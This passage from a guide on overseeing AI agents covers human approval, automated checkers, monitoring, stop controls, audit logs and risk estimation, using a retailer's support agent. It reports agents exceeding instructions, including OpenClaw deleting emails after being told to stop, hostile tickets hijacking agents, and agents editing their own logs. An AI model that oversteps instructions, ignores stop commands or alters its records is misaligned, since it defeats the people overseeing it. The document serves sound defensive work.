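Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging them better may also have helped, but with 20 people per interface, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of those two interfaces. Even with the best interface, participants approved about a quarter of unsafe requests overall, in a study where half the requests were unsafe and participants had good reason to be suspicious.

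An approval should cover only the action shown on the screen, so the harness should request approval again if the amount or recipient changes afterwards. The agent must not be able to approve its own request. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* recommends that higher-risk approvals require something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

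### How often people approve without looking

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

An experiment in the newer post is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

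Anthropic had an interest in these results because it published them to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers. Even so, a refusal rate this low is a poor basis for treating a click as a security control. If the retailer's employees did no better, they would catch about three of the year's 24 hostile tickets.

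People outside the software industry also often approve agent actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, about eight seconds each.

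Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Another group in Yan's study first wrote rules to allow, block or ask about each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and got about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because each participant's rules determined which prompts appeared, and Yan recruited some of this group later, but it suggests that an organisation can't fix approval just by asking less often.

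Approval also seems to depend on the type of request. Among the participants who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, against 3% of individual permission requests, though some of those rejections probably concern design more than safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people cared whether they could undo an action, and that time and fatigue affected how closely they watched the agent.

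### What approval costs

At one minute per ticket, approving the retailer's 2,000 monthly tickets would take an employee about 33 hours a month, or roughly a fifth of a full-time job. That time nearly doubles if the email and the refund need separate approvals. Customers who write at night would also have to wait until someone is at work.

Under this kind of pressure, people often switch off the approval prompts. Auto-approval contributed to 80 of the 290 file-damage reports, and Anthropic says 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Even new users fully auto-approve about 20% of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

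Most organisations will therefore want approval only for selected actions. The retailer could require it for a second refund on the same order and for unusually large refund totals. The limit should apply to each customer's total, because an agent or an attacker can split a large refund into small ones. If 100 tickets a month needed approval and each took five minutes, the work would take a little over eight hours, and the employee would have time to open each order.

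Enforced limits have to cover every action that no longer requires human approval. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, because commands could run inside it without approval. That is worthwhile if the sandbox is sound, but a badly configured one would let harmful commands run without human review.

Another option is an automated approver. Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate model to check riskier tool calls, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

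The retailer couldn't copy this design unchanged. Anthropic's checker uses the user's messages to determine what the user authorised, and ignores tool results because they may contain an attacker's text. But the support agent's user may be the attacker, so a checker for refunds would have to rely on the order records and the retailer's policy instead.

### What an alert can still prevent

If a retailer's hijacked agent makes 30 calls a minute and an alert takes ten minutes to arrive, the agent will have made 300 calls by then. The retailer would lose $30,000 if each call issued a $100 refund, or expose 15,000 customer records to the agent if each call returned 50.

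When harm takes only one call, monitoring can largely only document it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, and the AI Risk Quadrant study judged that 38% of agents could finish irreversible actions before monitoring could respond.

Many losses grow through repetition. An agent that issued 30 refunds a minute from six in the evening until staff arrived at nine the next morning would issue 27,000. Stopping it after 300 would prevent almost 99% of them. Detection also limits how long an attacker can use stolen access, and it can reveal attempts that an enforced limit blocked, so staff can fix the weakness before an attempt succeeds.

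Software can shorten the delay by acting without waiting for a person. The payment service could pause refunds after 20 in an hour, which would limit a fast attack to $2,000. This would rarely affect honest customers, since the agent handles only about 67 tickets a day. OpenAI would restrict automatic responses to narrow steps that people have approved in advance, and leave ambiguous incidents to human judgement. That seems wise, because an attacker could trigger the pause to stop refunds for everyone else.

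Monitoring also needs to cover the tools. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that tools may operate outside a system's monitoring boundary, and recommend several independent monitors with records that staff can compare. The retailer could compare the refunds in the harness's log with the payment service's own list every hour. A refund that appears only in the payment service's list bypassed the harness.

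### Records that connect a person to an effect

An investigator who finds an improper refund has to work back from the payment to the request that caused it. Biometric Update describes a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. If the assistant uses a shared administrator account, the log shows that account and nothing about Emily. For the $80 refund, the retailer would need these records:

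| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | The customer's verified identity and the ticket number |
| Which agent acted? | The running copy, its model version and its credential |
| What did it attempt? | The tool, the arguments, the destination and the time |
| Who or what allowed it? | The rule that matched, or the approver and the text on the approver's screen |
| What happened? | The payment service's response and transaction number |

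Every record of a task should carry the same task number. Without it, the investigator has to match entries by time and amount, which is nearly hopeless if 200 refunds of $100 went out within a few minutes. The last row shows whether the payment service refused the attempt or paid the refund.

A vendor's product may provide these records, but not where an auditor expects them. Clinton says that Claude Cowork can stream each tool call, with its parameters and result, alongside the user's identity and session. In July 2026, however, Cowork's activity did not appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs, so a customer had to set up the stream to get these records. The stream also includes the text of prompts by default, so the retailer could easily end up with a second store of customer data. It should store references to sensitive text instead of the text itself where it can, and restrict who may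 read the rest.

An agent that can alter its own records can remove the evidence of what it did, either on an attacker's instructions or while cleaning up. The six agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it. The harness and the services should write the records and immediately send them to a separate system that rejects the agent's credentials. An agent with a shell on the same server as the harness may still be able to change an entry before it is sent, which is another reason to compare the log with the payment service's list.

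### Why stopping the agent is not enough

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent seems to have lost that instruction when it condensed her large inbox to fit its context. It started deleting messages and continued after she told it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

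Her stop command went to the model as text, just like her original instruction. A reliable stop control has to act on the harness or the machine, and staff must be able to use it from wherever they are.

Stopping the process doesn't cancel the tokens it has already received. Suppose an employee stops the support agent at 02:30. The harness makes no more calls, but a token that the payment service issued at 02:29 may still be valid. If an attacker has copied the token and the service doesn't tie it to the agent's machine, the attacker can keep issuing refunds.

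Revoking the agent's payment service token blocks new requests, but the service may still process 40 refunds that it has already accepted. The agent also keeps running, with customer records in its context and a separate credential for the mail service that still works. Staff therefore have to stop the agent, revoke every credential it holds and cancel pending work at each service.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to be ready to cut an agent's network access and its connection to the model, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Cutting off the model ends the agent loop because the harness receives no further instructions. A script the agent has already started can keep running without the model, so cutting network access matters too.

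Staff may hesitate to use a single switch that shuts everything down, because it also stops honest customers' tickets. Cowork's administrators can disable all connectors for every user, including in active sessions, but they can also remove one group's access or switch off write actions on one connector. Clinton recommends planning all three levels in advance. The retailer could then stop refunds at the first doubt and let the agent keep answering questions.

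Next, staff repair what they can, for example by cancelling refunds that haven't cleared and restoring the database. They also need a written condition for restarting. A rule such as "restart when the known flaw is fixed" would have allowed OpenAI's premature restart of its cyber evaluations in July. Requiring a tester to confirm that the whole route was closed might have prevented it.

### Drills and times

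OpenAI recommends rehearsing at least a compromised capability and an attempted transfer of sensitive data before giving an agent broad autonomy. The reviewer can include both scenarios in the following drills, using invented customers and a payment service that moves no real money. The people on duty shouldn't know when a drill will start.

| Drill | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Mix invented harmful requests into the approvers' ordinary queue, early and late in a shift | Share refused, seconds per decision, and honest requests refused by mistake |
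| Change the recipient after approval, then try to approve a request with the agent's own credentials | Whether the harness blocks both |
| Leave an approval request unanswered | Time until it expires, and whether the action stays blocked |
| Have the agent make unusual but harmless calls at 30 a minute, on a weekday and on a Sunday night | Times of the first call, the alert, the first human response and the decision to stop |
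| Stop the agent while refunds are pending and an export is running | Times of the last tool call, the last successful use of any token and the last effect at another service |
| Try to edit, delete and switch off the logs with the agent's credentials | Whether each attempt fails, and how soon someone notices |
| Give an investigator from outside the project one improper refund | Time needed to identify the customer, agent, action and approver, and any guesses along the way |
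| Disable only the refund tool, then restore it | Time until active sessions lose it, tickets still handled, and who authorised the restart |

The Sunday-night drill might begin at 02:00 and produce an alert at 02:10. The employee on call reads it at 02:25 and stops the agent at 02:30, and the payment service finishes its pending refunds at 02:34. By then the agent has made 900 calls, 600 of them after the alert. A faster alert would shorten only the first 10 of these 34 minutes. The retailer would gain more by letting the employee on call stop refunds from a phone without first asking a manager.

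## Estimating and accepting the risk that remains

The tests and drills give the reviewer separate results, such as how often the model followed a hostile ticket, which limits held and how long staff took to stop the agent. The reviewer needs to use these to estimate how likely each serious harm is over the next year and how large it could get, so that the risk owner can decide whether the agent may run for that year.

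### From one ticket to a year

If each attack succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. All n attacks in a year fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose, with invented rates, that all 24 of the year's hostile tickets ask for other customers' records and that the model follows 2% of such tickets. The chance of at least one success in the year is 1 − 0.98^24, or about 38%. The average number of successes a year is 24 × 2%, or 0.48, which is higher than 0.38 because some years would have more than one success.

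The retailer then adds a filter to its mail service to block outgoing messages that contain another customer's data. If the filter misses 10% of the messages a hijacked agent sends, a hostile ticket gets past both controls 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2% of the time, and the yearly chance falls to 4.7%.

### Controls that fail together

The 4.7% estimate is right only if the filter's 10% miss rate holds for the messages a hijacked agent would really send. The project team may have measured that rate on plain lists of names and addresses. An attacker who can get the model to send out records can also tell it to disguise them, for instance by spelling every address backwards. The filter may then miss them, so one ticket could defeat both controls. If the filter missed half of the attacks that succeeded against the model, 1% of hostile tickets would get through and the yearly chance of a leak would be 21%,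 more than four times the first estimate.

In general:

chance that both fail = chance that the model follows the ticket × chance that the block fails when the model has followed it

The block's overall failure rate can be used for the last term only if the two failures are independent, meaning that the block is no more likely to fail on the tickets that fool the model than on any others. Assuming independence can produce implausibly low failure rates. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion times. Few measurements exist to support such figures. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much a layer is worth.

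Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested controls that check an agent's proposed actions. The test included 560 actions that the controls should have blocked. One control was a set of fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of controls | Share each missed alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed in the test |
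|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge failed almost independently, but the two judges both missed the same dangerous actions nearly five times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. A judge from another vendor showed the same pattern, so using a second vendor may not help much. Some cases are hard for every judge, and Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the overlap to this difficulty, depending on the method. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) also finds that difficulty explains most of the shared failures among defences against jailbreaking.

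Yang also found that a control's score on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other controls. Extra rules cut the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. No attacker in the study adapted to the controls, but someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without such an attacker, the rules missed 53% on one unfamiliar set of cases. So the retailer can't assume that its block would fail independently of the model just because it uses fixed rules.

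The reviewer can measure the combination directly. Suppose testers send 1,000 hostile tickets and the model follows 20 of them. The testers then pass the 20 resulting emails to the block, which stops 18. This supports the 10% estimate only weakly, because with so few emails the block's true failure rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

### What a run of clean tests shows

Even when no test attack succeeds, a reviewer can estimate an upper limit on the attack's success rate. If the true rate were 1%, 300 independent tests would all come out clean with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. After 300 clean tests, the reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. By the **rule of three**, the upper limit after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. Medical researchers use this rule for side effects that nobody in a trial has had, and *Systematic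 reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

For the retailer, 1% per ticket again means a 21% chance a year. This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. To lower the yearly limit to 1%, the testers would need about 7,200 tests without a failure. A single failure in the original 300 would raise the per-ticket limit to about 1.6%.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that it takes 299 tests with no harmful outcome to show, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate is below 1%. The same number of tests provides much weaker evidence about rarer harms. If 520 tests produce no harm, the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by less than a quarter.

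A good tester can provide more evidence per attempt than a long list of prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a testing campaign would break 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If the campaign fails to break a system, the odds that the system is weak fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from a fixed benchmark would take about 4,400 prompts for a harm with a 0.1% rate. A campaign that breaks weak and strong systems equally often would provide no evidence. These percentages are invented, and a reviewer rarely knows them for a real tester, but the example is a good reason to ask how the same testers did against other deployments.

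The rule of three also requires independent tests. If the testers wrote 30 attacks and sent each one ten times, they have 300 results but perhaps only 30 independent ones. The upper limit is then about 10% per ticket, and the yearly chance could be above 90%. Developers' published results have similar problems. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several near-zero results and finds that one came from repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted tasks with up to 30 attempts each. If a provider reports 0% without the number of tests, the retailer can't calculate an upper limit, and the 0% may be rounded.

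A clean result also depends on how thoroughly the testers checked. A tester who read the agent's replies but not the log could record 300 clean tests and miss several disclosures.

Even with careful detection and independent tests, the limit covers only attacks like the ones in the sample. If the testers used only English text in the body of a ticket, their 300 tests don't measure the risk from an attack in an attachment or an old order note. CAISI's far more successful new attacks show how different the next attack can be.

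### Why a limit on impact is firmer evidence

The yearly chance can also be wrong by a large factor for reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of the tests:

- **The number of attacks is a guess.** If word spread that the agent could be fooled and the retailer received 240 hostile tickets instead of 24, the yearly chance with a block that fails 10% of the time would go from 4.7% back up to 38%.
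- **Attacks may succeed or fail together.** The formula is for separate attempts with the same chance of success. Suppose instead there is a 2% chance that someone publishes an attack that works on every ticket. The yearly chance of a disclosure would then be 2% rather than 38%, but in the bad year all 24 tickets would succeed.
- **Most tickets are honest.** The calculation leaves out mistakes and overreach on the other 23,976 tickets. If 300 ordinary test tickets produced no mistakes, the agent could still mishandle about 240 real ones a year.
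- **Losses vary.** One customer's address in the hands of a violent former partner could do more harm than a thousand addresses in the hands of a spammer, and an average cost per record would hide this.

An enforced limit on impact is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how many attacks arrive or how clever they are. Suppose each disclosed record costs the retailer $10. Without a record limit, a successful ticket could disclose the whole table and cost $500,000. The exposure would be about $23,000 a year if the block fails 10% of the time, and about $107,000 if it fails half the time. With the limit of 50 records per ticket, one success costs $500, and those figures drop to about $23 and $107. The retailer still doesn't know how often the block fails, but that uncertainty now matters much less. Even if all 24 tickets succeeded, the disclosed records would cost $12,000.

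This leaves out the cost of investigating and reporting a breach, which a record limit reduces much less. The retailer still needs the daily cap across all tickets.

The limit is also easier to check, since the lookup tool should refuse a 51st record every time. It is not a guarantee, because someone may raise it later or there may be another route to the database. But a reviewer can look for both problems directly, which isn't possible with future attackers. The report should therefore lead with the largest loss the tested limits allow and give the likelihood as a range.

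### What the report should state

A risk owner should be able to read the report without having attended the tests. It needs at least the following:

- **System version.** The exact model, prompt, harness, tools, permissions and settings, with the dates of the tests. The model's name in the settings isn't enough. In Yang's study, one judge ran on a different version from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only trace was a field recording which model had answered each call.
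- **Scope and exclusions.** What the reviewer examined, what the provider vouched for, and what nobody checked.
- **Tests and attempts.** The number of attempts for each harmful effect, how many were really independent, who wrote the attacks, and what counted as a failure. Yang found that five conclusions reversed depending on whether sending an action to a human for review counted as stopping it. At the retailer it should count only if the employee then refuses the action.
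- **Findings.** Each weakness and the evidence for it. If the retailer repairs one before launch, the reviewer should add the retest and leave the original result in place, as NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) requires of assessors.
- **Remaining harmful paths.** Every route from a cause to a serious effect that is still open, with its likelihood and impact. One path may combine several findings that each look minor.
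- **Uncertainty.** The range around each estimate, and the assumption that would change it most.
- **Risk owner, expiry date and changes that require a new review.**

An entry for one path might look like this, using the same invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Support agent, configuration 14, tested 7 to 11 December 2026. The log recorded the model version for every call. |
| Path | A hostile ticket gets the agent to look up other customers and email their records to the sender in a disguised form. |
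| Tests | Two testers sent 1,000 hostile tickets and revised them as they went. The model followed 20. The outbound block stopped 18 of the 20 emails. |
| Likelihood | 4.7% a year with 24 hostile tickets, or 21% if attackers learn to disguise records well enough to beat the block half the time. |
| Impact | Up to 50 records per ticket. The lookup tool refused all 40 requests for a 51st record. Nobody can reverse a disclosure. |
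| Uncertainty | The number of hostile tickets is a guess. With only 20 emails, the block's failure rate could be as high as 28%, which would make the yearly chance about 13%. |
| Not tested | Text hidden in images, and how long the model provider keeps the records. |
| Recommended change | Let the agent read only the logged-in customer's record, and send guests' requests to an employee. |
| Decision | The head of customer service accepts the risk until 31 March 2027, by which date the recommended change must be live. |
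| Review again if | The model, prompt, tools, permissions or block change, staff find more than four hostile tickets in a month, or any record leaks. |

The entry is specific enough for the risk owner to make a decision. "Medium risk of data disclosure" would fit the same evidence, but she couldn't tell from it whether the worst case was 50 records or 50,000.

### Accepting, reducing, transferring or avoiding the risk

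The reviewer estimates the risk but shouldn't accept it on the retailer's behalf. Under NIST's framework, which it developed mainly for US federal agencies, only a senior "authorizing official" can do that. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, this is the chief information officer. A private company can use the same procedure voluntarily, with its risk owner in that role:

1. The official receives a package containing a summary, the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports and a plan for fixing the known weaknesses.
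2. With advice from security and privacy staff, the official determines how large the risk is.
3. The organisation chooses a response to each risk. If it repairs a control, assessors test that control again.
4. The official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and either authorises the system or refuses.

An authorisation comes with conditions and normally an end date. It can be short, for example to allow a live test before every control is in place, and it can limit the number of users or require extra logging. The official can't delegate the decision to accept the risk. NIST asks officials to consider harm to individuals and other organisations as well as their own. In the case of the support agent, the retailer would be accepting a risk to 50,000 customers who have no say in the decision. The risk owner can reasonably decide that the company can afford to lose $12,000, but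 she isn't entitled to risk a customer's safety to get faster replies.

Acceptance is one of several possible responses. The Art of Service's *RMF Authorize Step* also lists avoiding, mitigating, sharing and transferring the risk.

To **reduce** the risk, the retailer could make the change recommended in the sample entry. If a tenth of its 2,000 monthly tickets come from guests and each lookup takes an employee three minutes, the lookups would take ten hours a month.

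The retailer could **transfer** part of the risk by buying insurance or negotiating a contract in which the model provider pays for certain losses. This could cover legal costs and compensation, but it wouldn't get the addresses back, and an insurer may exclude losses from a weakness the report had already identified. OpenAI's guide also says that whoever deployed the agent, in this case the retailer, remains responsible for the outcome, even though a provider may run much of the system.

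To **avoid** the risk, the retailer could remove the lookup tool. The agent would then answer only general questions, and employees would have to handle every ticket about an order. Removing a tool makes most sense when it adds little or when nobody can limit the harm it could do.

If the risk owner accepts a risk, the weakness stays in the report and the retailer keeps watching for changes that would make it worse. NIST notes that some residual risk remains whatever the response. Even after the recommended change, a thief who has stolen a customer's password could still get that customer's record.

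### Changes that require a new review

An expiry date forces a new decision even when nothing obvious has happened, but agents often change before that date. NIST recommends defining in advance the events that trigger an immediate review. Its examples include new threats, significant changes to the system, changes in the supply chain and a new authorising official. OpenAI also lists new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments as triggers.

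Most of these don't require repeating everything. Under NIST's framework, the organisation retests the controls that the change affects and reuses earlier results where it can. For the support agent, the list could be:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or prompt | The attack tests and the tests for unrequested actions, with a quick check of every limit |
| New tool, or a new action in an existing one | The authority map and the tests of tools in combination |
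| Wider permissions, or an exception to a limit | Direct tests of the limit, and the estimate of the largest loss |
| More hostile tickets than the report assumed | The yearly likelihood |
| An incident, or an attack that one control only just stopped | The whole path, and every other path that relies on the same control |
| A new risk owner | The decision to accept |

After a model upgrade, the reviewer should also check for paths that the old model never tried, like the one Anthropic's incident-response agent found.

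The last row is easy to forget. If the head of customer service leaves, her successor could inherit a risk without knowing about it. NIST requires a new official to review the package and then either accept the risk in writing or reject it. Without a full reauthorisation, the official may set new conditions but can't extend the original end date.

Someone also has to notice the change. Clinton argues that reviewing a risk register (the organisation's list of known risks) only every quarter is too slow for agents, and he recommends automating it. Every night, the retailer's deployment software could compare the live configuration with the one in the report. A model could also help by gathering evidence for the register, but it shouldn't be able to extend its own authorisation.

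### How much risk is acceptable

Clinton writes that a security chief's job is to make the risk of agents understandable and bounded, rather than zero, so that people with the authority to accept it can do so deliberately. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners instead advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

Clinton mainly argues that refusing to approve agents has its own risks. If the security team says no, employees may secretly connect agents to company systems, with no monitoring and usually no off switch. For example, a support employee who pastes customer records into a personal AI account could do more damage than an approved agent with a 50-record limit. Clinton also warns that approval without controls leads to incidents, and that the first serious one will set back a company's whole AI programme. He gives no figures for how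 often refusal leads to secret use, and he works for a company that sells agents. His argument is still plausible, and the retailer can partly check it by looking for unapproved agents in its inventory.

The agencies argue for caution mainly because they consider the methods for evaluating agents too immature for reliable validation. Until these methods improve, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. If a company can't measure a risk well, its claim to have bounded that risk may be wrong. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to an agent, including dropping a repetitive task that has little value. They have no product to sell, but they also don't bear the losses if customer service is slower.

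The agencies' advice is difficult to apply literally. The guidance doesn't define how much risk counts as low, and almost any support agent that can look up an order handles personal data. The agencies also seem to expect that many organisations won't keep to low-risk tasks, since the guidance covers human approval for high-impact actions at length, which organisations would hardly need if they did.

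Both sides recommend starting small and expanding gradually. This limits the damage from early mistakes, but a pilot without incidents provides little evidence about how the agent handles attacks. If the retailer gave the agent 100 tickets a month for three months, the chance that even one was hostile would be only about one in four. The 300 tickets would provide some evidence about ordinary errors, but the retailer would still need testers to learn about attacks.

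Clinton and the agencies disagree about whether enforced limits can make a sensitive task acceptable now. Clinton's position is stronger where the limits are easy to test and the retailer can afford the worst loss they allow. For example, the limits on the refund tool would keep the loss from 24 successful attacks to $2,400. The agencies' caution is more convincing where the harm is irreversible and prevention depends largely on the model's behaviour, as it does when the agent can search all 50,000 customer records. The risk owner can therefore authorise the refund tool and refuse the unrestricted lookup.
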